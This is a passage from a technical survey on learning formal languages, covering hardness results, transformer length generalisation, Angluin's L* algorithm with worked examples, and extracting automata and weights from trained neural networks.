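Nobody has proved the assumption behind the Kearns–Valiant theorem either. The assumption is about how much harder inverting RSA or factoring becomes as the numbers grow, so factoring one particular large number does not refute it. The theorem does not apply to quantum computers, which could factor in polynomial time with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

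Other work relies less on factoring. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) proves that learning regular expressions is hard if any one of three assumptions holds. These assumptions concern pseudorandom generators, random logic formulas and noisy parity equations. But a regular expression can be exponentially shorter than the smallest DFA for the same language, so this result does not establish the same for DFAs. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) uses NP-hardness alone to derive limits on learners that must use few examples as well as little time.

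These results concern the worst case. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) points out that the cryptographic results use specially constructed "bad" distributions, and that nobody has proved a hardness result for DFAs with randomly chosen transitions and accepting states. The hardness also doesn't extend to small machines, since a computer can try all 64 two-state DFAs.

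### How long the training strings must be

A PAC guarantee does not extend to strings longer than those in training. For DFAs with at most *n* states, correct labels for all strings of length less than *n*² are enough to identify the language, by Rabin and Scott's product bound. Researchers have looked for a similar length for transformers.

Much of this work uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, "more *a*s than *b*s" is a single comparison. C-RASP programs compute the same languages as transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, the step that gathers information from earlier positions. According to the C-RASP hypothesis, transformers trained on short strings generalise to longer ones exactly when a C-RASP program for the language exists. Last bit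 has such a program, which only has to inspect the final symbol, but parity has none. The two languages have equally small DFAs, but the hypothesis predicts that a transformer will extend only last bit to longer strings.

Experiments in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) support the hypothesis for a range of regular languages. After training on strings of up to 200 symbols, transformers stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 symbols if the language was in C-RASP. For the other languages, accuracy fell as the strings got longer.

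The hypothesis does not specify a sufficient training length, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate one from the size of the program. This holds even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, the paper constructs a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. The counts of different symbols in the string represent the values of the variables. If the equation has no solution, the program is equivalent to one that rejects everything. If the length bound were computable, anyone could find out whether the equation is solvable by trying all strings up to that length, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all equations. An enumerating learner can still identify every C-RASP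 program in the limit, but it can't calculate when to stop, even if it knows the program's maximum size.

A bound does exist for transformers that also round inside attention, as they do on real hardware. Yang and colleagues show that strings exponentially long in the size of the program are enough, and that some programs need strings that long. For example, a program that checks for exactly *n* *a*s takes only about log *n* symbols to write, but if *a* is the only letter, the program accepts a single string, of length *n*.

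There are doubly exponentially many strings of up to exponential length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner needs only exponentially many of them. If two programs of this restricted kind differ, they differ on a string with a short compressed description, such as "*a* repeated 1,024 times". The learner can therefore ignore all other strings, though those that remain may still be exponentially long.

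Zetzsche and colleagues apply their result to a bounded version of parity, which consists of strings with an even number of *a*s, up to 2*k*. This language has a C-RASP program, yet transformers fail to generalize to longer strings even at moderate *k*. The program has to list the permitted counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), so its size grows with *k*, and the upper bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with *k*. A program for "more than *k* *a*s" only has to store *k* in binary, so its bound is polynomial in *k*. On this second task, four-layer transformers kept an accuracy of at least 93.8% on strings up to three times the training length, for every tested *k* from 2 to 64. The experiments fit the theory, but an upper bound does not establish that bounded parity needs many examples, and the experiments did not measure how the required number grows with *k*.

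### A few long strings or many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) bounds the number and length of training strings together. It considers transformers that use fixed precision throughout and have no built-in information about position. An automaton can track whether such a transformer and its target have disagreed so far. This automaton never returns to a state it has left, so the number of times it can change state is bounded. If the alphabet has *s* symbols, each random symbol moves the automaton to a new state with probability at least 1/*s*, until it reaches a state it can never leave. A string that ends before then may not reveal how the transformer and its target behave on longer strings.

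When *s* = 2 and *C* = 10, the theorem guarantees that at least one in 1,024 random strings of length 10 gets to the end, and at least 59% of strings of length 20. The error bound is inversely proportional to the number of strings times this fraction, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Making the strings even longer helps little. The theorem doesn't cover parity, because any automaton for it must keep moving back and forth between states.

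The theorem covers both a learner that picks any weights that fit the data and one that draws weights at random until they fit. The number of examples the random learner needs depends partly on the size of the smallest network that computes the target, because a simpler function has more weight settings that compute it. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) uses the same idea to derive bounds on the number of examples from small C-RASP programs, including one for properly nested brackets.

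To test the theory on ordinary gradient training, Henry and colleagues trained transformers on three families of tasks, such as detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. They kept only the runs that fit the training data perfectly and tested them on strings five times as long. The transformers needed far fewer training strings when those strings were longer, and they needed more and longer strings for more complex targets. The size of the trained network mattered less than the theory predicts. The theory does not yet give realistic numbers for a particular model, because its constants are very large and depend on the precision of the arithmetic.

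### Measuring how much data a network needs

Experiments that vary the amount of data are easy to misread, because adding examples of one kind can change other properties of the training set. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained networks on strings from a random generator with two branches, one producing runs of *a*s and the other producing strings with an odd number of *b*s. Making the second branch more likely adds parity examples, but it also changes the typical length of the training strings. The researchers therefore built a sampler that fixes how often the generator visits a chosen state without changing the generator's probabilities.

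They compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, by measuring how far each network's next-symbol predictions were from the true probabilities. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformers' error at the state for odd counts levelled off, while the LSTMs' error fell to about a tenth of that level.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also used randomly generated automata with 50 states. Without the sampler, networks seemed to get worse at predicting a symbol as it became more common, up to about 250 occurrences. This was because the automata that rarely produced the symbol happened to be easier to learn, which hid the benefit of extra examples. When the researchers used the sampler, the networks improved as the symbol became more common.

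### Training for exact correctness

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) used gradient training to look for networks that are correct on inputs of any length. Their network reads one cell of an unlimited grid at a time, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. It learns from traces of a hand-written program that does the task. A trace lists what the program read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. A trace gives much more information than a yes/no label or a final answer.

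Several networks trained on 25 traces of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, added 5,000-digit numbers without a mistake in the tests. Decimal multiplication took 10,000 traces with numbers of at most five digits, and the best networks passed every test up to 1,000 digits, the longest the researchers tried.

The training data did not determine these results. Papazov and colleagues constructed a wrong controller for binary addition that reproduces every possible trace on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. It has 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct program. They also trained networks large enough to represent this controller, and five of the six configurations passed all the tests. Gradient training seems to favour the correct rule here, but they have not explained why or established when it can be relied on to do so.

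Longer tests cannot settle the question in general. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take two such controllers and calculate a length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program ever stops. The product bound for DFAs does not apply because the grid gives a controller unlimited memory.

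They therefore extracted finite controllers from the trained networks and proved them correct on inputs of every length, with proofs that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated. The eight proofs cover binary and decimal arithmetic and a controller that can simulate any Turing machine on binary inputs. The guarantee for the networks themselves depends on further assumptions about how their activations behave on every input. The researchers support these assumptions with experiments but have not proved them.

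## Learning an automaton by asking questions

If the cryptographic assumption behind the Kearns–Valiant theorem holds, no efficient learner can learn DFAs from random labelled strings alone. A learner can do much better if it can choose its own strings. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds the exact minimal DFA for an unknown concept. The number of questions it needs is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample it receives.

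L* uses two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner names a string and the teacher says whether it belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete DFA. The teacher either confirms that it computes the concept or returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly. Angluin called a teacher who can answer both kinds "minimally adequate". The teacher can return any counterexample, including a needlessly long one.

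### The observation table

*Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* (Easwaran, 2005) presents the algorithm and most of its proof. The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a string and each column for a suffix, and each entry is the label of the string formed by appending the column's suffix to the row's string. The upper rows stand for strings that the learner uses to name states. The lower rows stand for those strings extended by one symbol, except for extensions that already have an upper row. The table starts with one upper row and one column, both for the empty string.

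If two rows differ in some column, that column's suffix distinguishes their strings, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem the strings lead to different states. The learner treats strings with identical rows as equivalent for now, although a suffix it has not tried may still distinguish them.

The table must be closed and consistent before the learner can build a DFA from it. It is closed if every lower row matches some upper row. If a lower row matches none, its string leads to a new state, so the learner moves that row to the upper part and adds lower rows for the string's one-symbol extensions. The table is consistent if any two strings with matching upper rows still have matching rows after we append the same symbol to both. If appending a symbol *a* gives rows that differ, they differ in the column for some suffix *e*. The learner then adds a column for *ae*, which separates the two original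 strings.

A closed and consistent table defines a hypothesis with one state for each distinct upper row. The start state is the row of the empty string, and a state accepts if its entry in the empty-suffix column is "yes". Reading *a* in the state of a string *s* leads to the state whose row matches that of *sa*. Closedness ensures that this state exists, and consistency ensures that it is the same for all strings *s* that share an upper row.

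The learner then makes an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the upper rows, fills in the missing entries and repairs the table again.

### Parity, last bit and a counter

Suppose the target is parity. The learner first asks about the empty string, 0 and 1, and the answers are yes, yes and no. The table is not closed, because the only upper row contains "yes" and the row for 1 contains "no". The learner moves 1 to the upper part and asks about its extensions, 10 and 11. The answers are no and yes, so the row for 10 matches the row for 1, and the row for 11 matches the row for the empty string. The table is now closed and consistent, with two states. The hypothesis is the parity machine, which one equivalence query confirms.

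The same five queries also identify the last-bit concept. A third concept, which accepts a string when its number of 1s is a multiple of three, gives a different set of answers.

| String | Parity | Last bit | Multiple of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | yes | no |
| 11 | yes | no | no |

Parity and last bit differ here only on 10 and 11, which are missing from the ambiguous training strings. L* must query both, because it needs a destination for every symbol from every state it has discovered. When the target is last bit, 10 matches the empty string and 11 matches 1, so L* builds the last-bit machine.

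For multiples of three, both 10 and 11 match 1. The table is again closed and consistent, and it gives a two-state hypothesis that accepts only strings without 1s. This hypothesis is wrong, since the target has three states. The shortest counterexample is 111, which the target accepts. The learner adds 11 and 111 to the upper rows and asks about the new extensions.

With only the empty-suffix column, the table is then closed but not consistent. The rows for 1 and 11 both contain "no", but appending a 1 to each gives 11, which the target rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The learner therefore adds a column for the suffix 1.

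| Part | String | Empty suffix | Suffix 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty | yes | no | remainder 0 |
| Upper | 1 | no | no | remainder 1 |
| Upper | 11 | no | yes | remainder 2 |
| Upper | 111 | yes | no | remainder 0 |
| Lower | 0 | yes | no | remainder 0 |
| Lower | 10 | no | no | remainder 1 |
| Lower | 110 | no | yes | remainder 2 |
| Lower | 1110 | yes | no | remainder 0 |
| Lower | 1111 | no | no | remainder 1 |

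The table now has three distinct upper rows, and the second equivalence query confirms the hypothesis. The 18 entries involve 14 different strings. The counterexample already gave the label of one of them, 111, so the whole run takes 13 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

### Why the algorithm stops

Let *n* be the number of states in the minimal DFA for the target. Strings with different rows lead to different states of that DFA, so the table never has more than *n* distinct upper rows. Each repair adds at least one distinct upper row. To repair a table that is not closed, the learner moves up a row that matches no upper row. To repair one that is not consistent, it adds a column that separates two upper rows that used to match. Since the table starts with one upper row, the learner makes at most *n* − 1 repairs in the whole run.

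The number of wrong hypotheses is also limited. Easwaran shows that each hypothesis agrees with every entry in its table and has fewer states than any other DFA that does. The next hypothesis agrees with all the old entries and also classifies the counterexample correctly, so it is a different DFA and must have more states. After at most *n* − 1 counterexamples, the hypothesis has *n* states. The target's minimal DFA also agrees with the table and has *n* states, so the two must be the same.

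These limits also bound the number of membership queries. The table has at most *n* columns, because each one after the first comes from a repair. If no counterexample is longer than *m* symbols, the table has at most *n* + *m*(*n* − 1) upper rows. With *k* symbols in the alphabet, each upper row comes with at most *k* lower rows, so the number of entries is at most

(*k* + 1) · (*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) · *n*.

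For the counter, with *k* = 2 and *n* = *m* = 3, the bound is 81, well above the 18 entries in the example. For a fixed alphabet, the bound grows like *mn*². If the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample, *m* is less than *n*² by Rabin and Scott's product bound, so the bound is polynomial in *n* alone.

The argument requires that some DFA recognize the target. No DFA recognizes the set of properly nested brackets, so with that target the learner keeps finding new states, and the teacher can find a counterexample to every hypothesis.

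### Getting more from a counterexample

Adding every prefix of a long counterexample is wasteful. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a way to extract a single useful suffix with a binary search. Suppose the hypothesis misclassifies a string *w*. At each position in *w*, the learner can take the string that represents the hypothesis's current state and append the rest of *w*. At the first position, this gives *w* itself, with its correct label. At the last position, it gives the string for the final state, whose label is the hypothesis's wrong answer. The label must therefore change between two adjacent positions.

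The suffix after that change distinguishes two strings that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The learner adds the suffix as a column, which reveals a new state. For a counterexample of a million symbols, the search takes about 20 membership queries.

In the counter example, replacing the first symbol of 111 with its state name, 1, leaves the string unchanged. The first two symbols also lead to the state named 1, so replacing them gives 11, and the label changes from yes to no. The remaining suffix, 1, shows that 11 and 1 lead to different states. The complete table then involves eleven different strings instead of fourteen.

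The savings are much greater for larger machines. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a bound of (*k* + 1)*n*² membership queries for the table and about *n* log₂ *m* for the searches. With *n* = 50 states, *k* = 2 symbols and counterexamples of up to *m* = 1,000 symbols, this comes to about 8,000 queries, compared with a bound of about 7.4 million for the original method.

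The notes also show that one counterexample can be useful more than once. The target in their example accepts strings in which the number of *b*s leaves a remainder of three when divided by four. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything, so the teacher returns *bbb*. The second has two states but still rejects everything, so the teacher returns *bbb* again. Easwaran states a lemma that hypotheses in this variant always agree with the whole table, but the second hypothesis refutes it by rejecting *bbb*, which the table already records as accepted. The query bound still holds because it requires only that the upper rows remain distinct and that each counterexample leads to a new upper row.

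*Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a similar bound for L#, a newer algorithm that stores the teacher's answers in a tree. For Mealy machines, which produce an output symbol at every step, L# needs at most (*k* + 1)*n*(*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1)⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1 queries, or 8,161 for the 50-state example. The bound holds for every teacher, including one who has not chosen a machine in advance and picks each answer to prolong the learning.

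L* also assumes that the machine can be reset to its start state before each query, which is impossible for a robot exploring a building. Rivest and Schapire therefore replaced the reset with a homing sequence, a fixed input whose outputs reveal which state the machine has reached. For the counter, the single symbol 1 is enough. If the counter starts at remainder 0, the answers before and after the symbol are yes and no. From remainder 1 they are no and no, and from remainder 2 they are no and yes.

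### What equivalence queries contribute

Suppose a machine accepts exactly one string, a secret sequence of 20 binary digits. It needs only 22 states, 21 to track progress through the secret and one shared by all strings that deviate from it or continue past its end. Angluin shows that a learner limited to membership queries may have to try almost every possible 20-digit sequence.

The proof uses a teacher who delays choosing the secret and answers "no" to every query. Each answer rules out at most one of the 2^20 candidates. As long as at least two candidates remain, the learner cannot tell which is correct. It therefore needs 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 queries in the worst case, even if it knows that the target is a single string of length 20.

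With equivalence queries, L* first proposes a machine that rejects everything, so the only possible counterexample is the secret string. If later counterexamples are no longer than 20 symbols, the general bound for the original algorithm is 29,172 membership queries. The Rivest–Schapire version needs fewer than 1,600.

The counterexample is essential. If the teacher only answers "no" to a wrong hypothesis, the same strategy still works for the teacher, because each rejected hypothesis also rules out at most one secret. Wissmann's machine-checked proof shows that no polynomial number of queries is always enough in this case. For any polynomial *P*, there is a length *n* for which *P*(*n* + 2) is less than 2^*n*. After *P*(*n* + 2) queries, at least one string of length *n* could still be the secret, and its machine has only *n* + 2 states.

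Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* notes that counterexamples without membership queries are also not enough for efficient learning. The difficulty can remain even when the counterexamples provide enough information. Angluin describes a learner that proposes the majority vote of all the concepts that still fit, so every counterexample eliminates at least half of them. For the about 87 trillion seven-state machines, 46 counterexamples would be enough to single out one concept. But a direct implementation would have to keep track of all those machines, and a seven-state machine may not be able to compute the majority vote.

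More informative answers can make up for the lack of counterexamples. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) studies programs that, when they reject an input, also reveal whether some continuation would have made it valid. With these answers, twenty queries are enough to find the secret one digit at a time, as with a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. The paper's algorithm, PL*, adapts L* to use these answers.

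Easwaran describes a randomised algorithm by Rivest and Schapire that, with high probability, learns permutation automata without counterexamples. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same state. Parity and the counter are permutation automata, but last bit is not, because a 0 takes both of its states to the same one. The machine for the secret string is not one either, because every wrong digit leads to the same dead end.

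### Random tests instead of a teacher

A teacher who has the target's DFA can answer both kinds of query efficiently, by running the DFA on a string or comparing it with the hypothesis. In some special cases a program can check its own hypotheses. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) describes one that acts as both learner and teacher for certain logical formulas about sequences that finite automata generate. When the target is a black box, such as a program or a trained transformer, the learner can usually run it on any string, but has no guaranteed way to get a counterexample when its hypothesis is wrong. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) applies query learning to trained transformers.

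If the learner knows a limit on the target's number of states, it can replace an equivalence query by testing its hypothesis on every string up to a certain length. If the target has at most three states, then by Rabin and Scott's product bound the wrong two-state hypothesis must fail on one of the 63 strings of length five or less. For the secret string, where the hypothesis has one state and the target has 22, the learner would test all strings of up to 21 symbols, about 4.2 million.

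Angluin's alternative is to test each hypothesis on correctly labeled strings drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If the hypothesis misclassifies a string, that string serves as the counterexample. If it classifies all of them correctly, the learner accepts the hypothesis and stops.

The number of tests has to grow from one hypothesis to the next. As in the PAC bound for a finite class, a hypothesis whose error exceeds ε passes *q* independent tests with probability less than e^(−ε*q*). If the learner used the same *q* for every hypothesis, the risk of accepting a bad one could add up over many stages, and the number of stages is unknown in advance. The learner therefore allows a risk of δ/2^(*i*+1) at stage *i*, counting from 0. These risks add up to no more than δ, however many stages there are. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) divides the risk in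 the same way.

Setting e^(−ε*q*) equal to δ/2^(*i*+1) and solving for *q* gives the number of tests at stage *i*:

*q*ᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + (*i* + 1) ln 2) / ε, rounded up.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis needs (2.996 + 0.693) / 0.05 = 73.8 tests, which rounds up to 74. The second needs 88 and the third 102. Learning a 50-state target takes at most 50 stages, which require about 20,700 random strings in total if every stage runs in full.

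With this change, L* becomes an efficient PAC learner for DFAs. This is possible because membership queries let the learner follow up a random counterexample with strings it chooses.

The learner gives up exactness in return. Its hypothesis is only probably approximately correct on the sampled distribution, and may still be the wrong concept. Suppose the tests for the secret string are random sequences of 20 digits. The chance that the first 74 include the secret is about one in 14,000, so the learner will almost certainly accept the machine that rejects everything. That machine meets the PAC goal because it is wrong on fewer than one in a million of the sampled strings.

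The distribution of test strings matters even for small machines. Suppose every test string is a run of 0s, with or without a single 1 at the end. L* can still distinguish parity from last bit, because it queries 10 and 11 itself. But if the target is the three-state counter, the first hypothesis accepts only strings without any 1s, which is correct on every possible test string, so no number of tests will expose the error. The accepted hypothesis is wrong on 340 of the 1,024 strings of length ten, and 74 tests drawn at random from those 1,024 would almost certainly have exposed the error.

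## Extracting automata and weights from a trained network

When the teacher is a trained network, answering a membership query only requires running the network on a string, but there is no practical way to answer an equivalence query exactly. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) ran L* with a recurrent network as the teacher and used the network's internal states to search for counterexamples.

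### Two automata for one network

The method divides the space of the network's activation vectors into cells and treats each cell as a state. To find the transition from a cell on a given symbol, it takes the first vector it found in that cell, feeds the network the symbol and notes which cell contains the new vector. Repeating this outwards from the starting vector produces a second automaton, alongside the one that L* proposes.

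If both automata describe the network, they must agree. The method therefore walks through them in parallel and looks for conflicts. If it reaches a string that the network and the L* automaton classify differently, that string is a counterexample. It may also find that one cell corresponds to two L* states, reached by strings *u* and *v*. L* never produces redundant states, so some suffix *s* distinguishes them. The method runs *us* and *vs* through the network. If the L* automaton misclassifies either string, that string is a counterexample. If it classifies both correctly, the cell is too coarse, and the method splits it by fitting a boundary between the vectors.

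Suppose L* has proposed the parity machine and all vectors are still in one cell. The empty string and the string 1 both lead to that cell, but they lead to different states of the parity machine. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, as the machine predicts, so the method splits the cell.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. Agreement between the two automata is weaker evidence, because each cell's transitions depend on a single vector, and other vectors in the cell may behave differently. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement does not guarantee that the L* automaton matches the network.

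The method works well on networks that have learned small automata. It extracted the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, whose DFAs have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random automata with five or ten states. With a limit of 30 seconds, 36 runs produced an automaton for exactly the target language. One run stopped too early, with a two-state automaton for a five-state target. An older method, which splits every dimension of the network's state space in two before it starts, produced automata with tens of thousands of states that still covered almost no long strings.

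The search also found errors in networks that had classified every training string and all 2,000 test strings correctly.

| Target language | Training strings | String the network wrongly accepts | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 25.net | no @ |
| Letters mixed with the digits 1 to 5 in order | 20,000 | aca11 | no 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| Lists in square brackets | 20,000 | [0,F | no closing bracket |

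For the language of digits in order, L* proposed the exact target automaton after 9.5 seconds. A less thorough search might have accepted this automaton, but after another 85 seconds the method found a counterexample, "aca11", which the network and the automaton classify differently. For the email network, random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

Random sampling also did badly on a network trained on nested brackets mixed with letters. It produced an automaton that handled brackets nested two deep, while the search through the network's states reached a depth of eight in the same time. Random strings over 28 symbols rarely contain deeply nested brackets. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

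When a network has learned something complicated, L* keeps adding states. The last automaton for the email network had 134 states and did little better than chance at predicting the network's outputs on the training set. For such networks, the individual counterexamples are more useful than the automaton.

### Transformers

Adriaensen and Maene extract Moore machines from transformers. Moore machines are DFAs whose states can carry any label, not just "accept" or "reject". Because a transformer does not pass a single state vector from one symbol to the next, they use the activations just before the final output step as the state, and rerun the transformer on the whole string whenever the string grows.

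Small one-layer transformers were trained on strings of length 32 to output the target machine's state after each symbol, with three training runs per language. For the language of strings that contain only 1s, every extraction returned the exact target machine, which predicted the transformer's outputs perfectly on strings of length 100.

For parity, two of the three extractions also returned the exact target. But over the last ten positions of strings of length 100, the transformers gave the correct state 46% of the time, and the extracted machines matched the transformers' outputs 50% of the time. Both figures are about what guessing between two states would give. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and the search for counterexamples had covered only short strings. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method recovers the correct machine whenever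 the transformer has learned the language. The parity runs show that it can also recover the correct machine when the transformer has not learned the language.

Extraction was more informative for transformers trained on positive examples alone. The machine extracted from a transformer trained on strings of 1s had only one state, an accepting one, so it accepted every string, and it matched the transformer's outputs perfectly. This is the over-generalisation that can occur, under Gold's theory, when a learner sees only positive examples.

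### Tree grammars and behaviour outside the assumed class

No DFA can capture nesting of unlimited depth, so *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts visibly pushdown grammars. Each symbol in these grammars has a fixed role: it opens a level, closes one or does neither. A well-matched string corresponds to a tree, and a version of L* for trees fills in a table whose rows are trees and whose columns are trees with a gap.

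An earlier version of the method found counterexamples by searching a recurrent network's internal states. Da Silva and Yovine test random trees instead, and run more tests on each successive hypothesis, as Angluin's random equivalence test does. The learner then needs only yes/no answers, so it can also work with transformers.

The earlier method also recorded "no" for every ill-matched string without querying the network. A guarantee from random testing then covers only the answers as modified by this rule, and the network could accept any number of ill-matched strings without affecting the result. Da Silva and Yovine therefore query the network on these strings too. If it accepts even one, no grammar of the assumed kind describes the network.

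On 15 targets that do belong to the class, none of the 24,228 queries about ill-matched strings were accepted. By contrast, a transformer trained on balanced brackets accepted 33 of the 78 ill-matched strings that came up during the run, yet the original rule still produced the correct two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. Anyone who saw only that grammar would have concluded that the transformer had learned to match brackets. When the learner also used the answers about ill-matched strings to build its automaton, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 such queries.

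The two runs give acceptance rates of 42% and 79% for the same network. Neither rate estimates the network's error rate, because the learner's search chose the strings. Da Silva and Yovine promise an error estimate in their abstract but explain later that their detector only collects examples. Estimating the error rate would require a separate random sample of ill-matched strings from a fixed distribution.

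### What the extracted states mean

An extracted automaton describes a network's behaviour on the strings that the search has tested, but much less of what the network stores. For any two states of an L* automaton, some suffix distinguishes the strings that lead to them, so a recurrent network's vectors after those strings must differ too. The vectors can differ in any way, though, and the network need not have one vector, or cluster of vectors, for each state.

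The network may also keep distinctions that the automaton lacks. For example, L* would return only two states for a network that computes parity by counting 1s modulo four. Comparing the automaton with the cells does not prevent this, because Weiss and colleagues allow several cells to correspond to one L* state.

For a transformer, even the inference that the vectors differ can fail. A transformer computes its output from the whole string, so the vector just before the output only has to determine the current answer. Suppose the target accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. A transformer could reject 1 and 11 with the same final vector and still accept 111. L* would need three states to describe its answers, although the final vector might take only two values. In Adriaensen and Maene's parity experiment, the final vectors must differ between states only because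 they trained the transformers to output the state.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, extract a DFA less directly, by first approximating the transformer with a continuous-state machine and then extracting the DFA from that machine. They acknowledge that the state transitions are simulated, because a transformer processes all symbols at once. Adriaensen and Maene object that the DFA's states correspond to those of the intermediate model, not to the transformer's.

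### When a list of inputs fixes a ReLU network

If a network's outputs determined its weights, an observer could also reconstruct its internal vectors. In ReLU networks, whose units compute max(*x*, 0), the outputs determine the weights at best up to two kinds of change that leave the function the same. One is reordering the units in a layer. The other is multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, max(2*x*, 0)/2 = max(*x*, 0).

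Sometimes even the complete function leaves more freedom than this. Consider two networks with two hidden units each:

max(*x*, 0) − max(*x* − 1, 0)

1 + max(−*x*, 0) − max(1 − *x*, 0)

Both networks compute a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. But the first network's units are active to the right of their thresholds and the second network's units are active to the left, so neither reordering the units nor rescaling them by positive factors turns one network into the other.

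In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an identifiable weight setting, meaning one that the network's function determines up to reordering and rescaling. All settings close enough to it are identifiable too. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, so the theorem does not imply that most weight settings are identifiable. They also construct whole regions of weight settings in which no unit is redundant, but the weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function.

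These results assume that the observer knows the function on every input. No finite list of inputs can distinguish all ReLU networks of a given architecture. The reason is that three units can produce a narrow triangular bump:

max(*x* − *a*, 0) − 2 max(*x* − *b*, 0) + max(*x* − *c*, 0)

If *b* is halfway between *a* and *c*, this function is zero except for a bump between *a* and *c*. Given any finite list of inputs, we can place the bump between two neighbouring ones. Doubling the bump's height then gives a different network with the same outputs on the whole list. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for networks with one input, and *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (Xia and Xu, 2025) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer and two or more inputs.

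A list tailored to one network can do better. Suppose a network has *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *m* units, each switching on at a different boundary. Xia and Xu construct (2*m* + 2)*md* input vectors that distinguish its function from that of every other network with *m* hidden units. For two inputs and three hidden units, the list has 48 vectors. Constructing it requires knowing the target, as with a characteristic sample for RPNI. The list determines the function, but more than one set of weights may still compute that function, as with the ramp.

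In practice the inputs are often given. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, provide a test that works for any list of inputs and almost any weight setting. They fix one outgoing weight of each hidden unit, which removes the freedom to rescale, and build a matrix of how each output on the list responds to a small change in each remaining weight or bias. If the rank of the matrix equals the number of remaining weights and biases, the only nearby weights that give the same outputs are rescaled copies.

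The network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and biases. Fixing three leaves ten, so a list needs at least ten inputs to determine them. Passing the local test rules out only nearby alternatives, and a very different set of weights might fit the same list. If a list did determine the weights globally, and the labels came from a network of the same architecture, every training run that fitted the list exactly would produce the same network, up to reordering and rescaling of the hidden units.

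### Smooth networks and exact outputs

The bump argument fails for smooth activation functions such as tanh, because networks built from them compute analytic functions, and an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for a network with *q* weights and biases, the outputs on almost any 2*q* + 1 inputs determine the function among all networks of that architecture. For the network with 13 weights and biases, 27 inputs are enough. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) shows that the outputs on such a set of inputs also determine the weights, up to the symmetries of tanh networks, for weight settings that meet a regularity condition.

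An observer who also sees the hidden activations needs far fewer inputs. When the activation function is one-to-one, as tanh is, the observer can invert it and solve a system of linear equations for each layer's weights. The number of inputs then only has to exceed the width of the widest layer, so four inputs would generally be enough for the small network.

These guarantees require exact outputs. Twenty-seven yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^27 functions, whereas 27 exact real numbers can distinguish infinitely many. Earlier work on rounded outputs proved that, under suitable assumptions, the worst-case root-mean-square error of any reconstruction method falls no faster than 1/√*m* as the number of inputs *m* grows, until *m* reaches a limit that can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

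Sarangi and colleagues also prove a PAC-style guarantee for ReLU networks with bounded weights. If two networks agree on enough random inputs, with high probability their functions are close on average over the distribution of those inputs. The number of inputs needed grows like *Lq* ln *q* for *L* layers, or like *q* ln *q* if the hidden activations are visible.

### Recovering attention heads with queries

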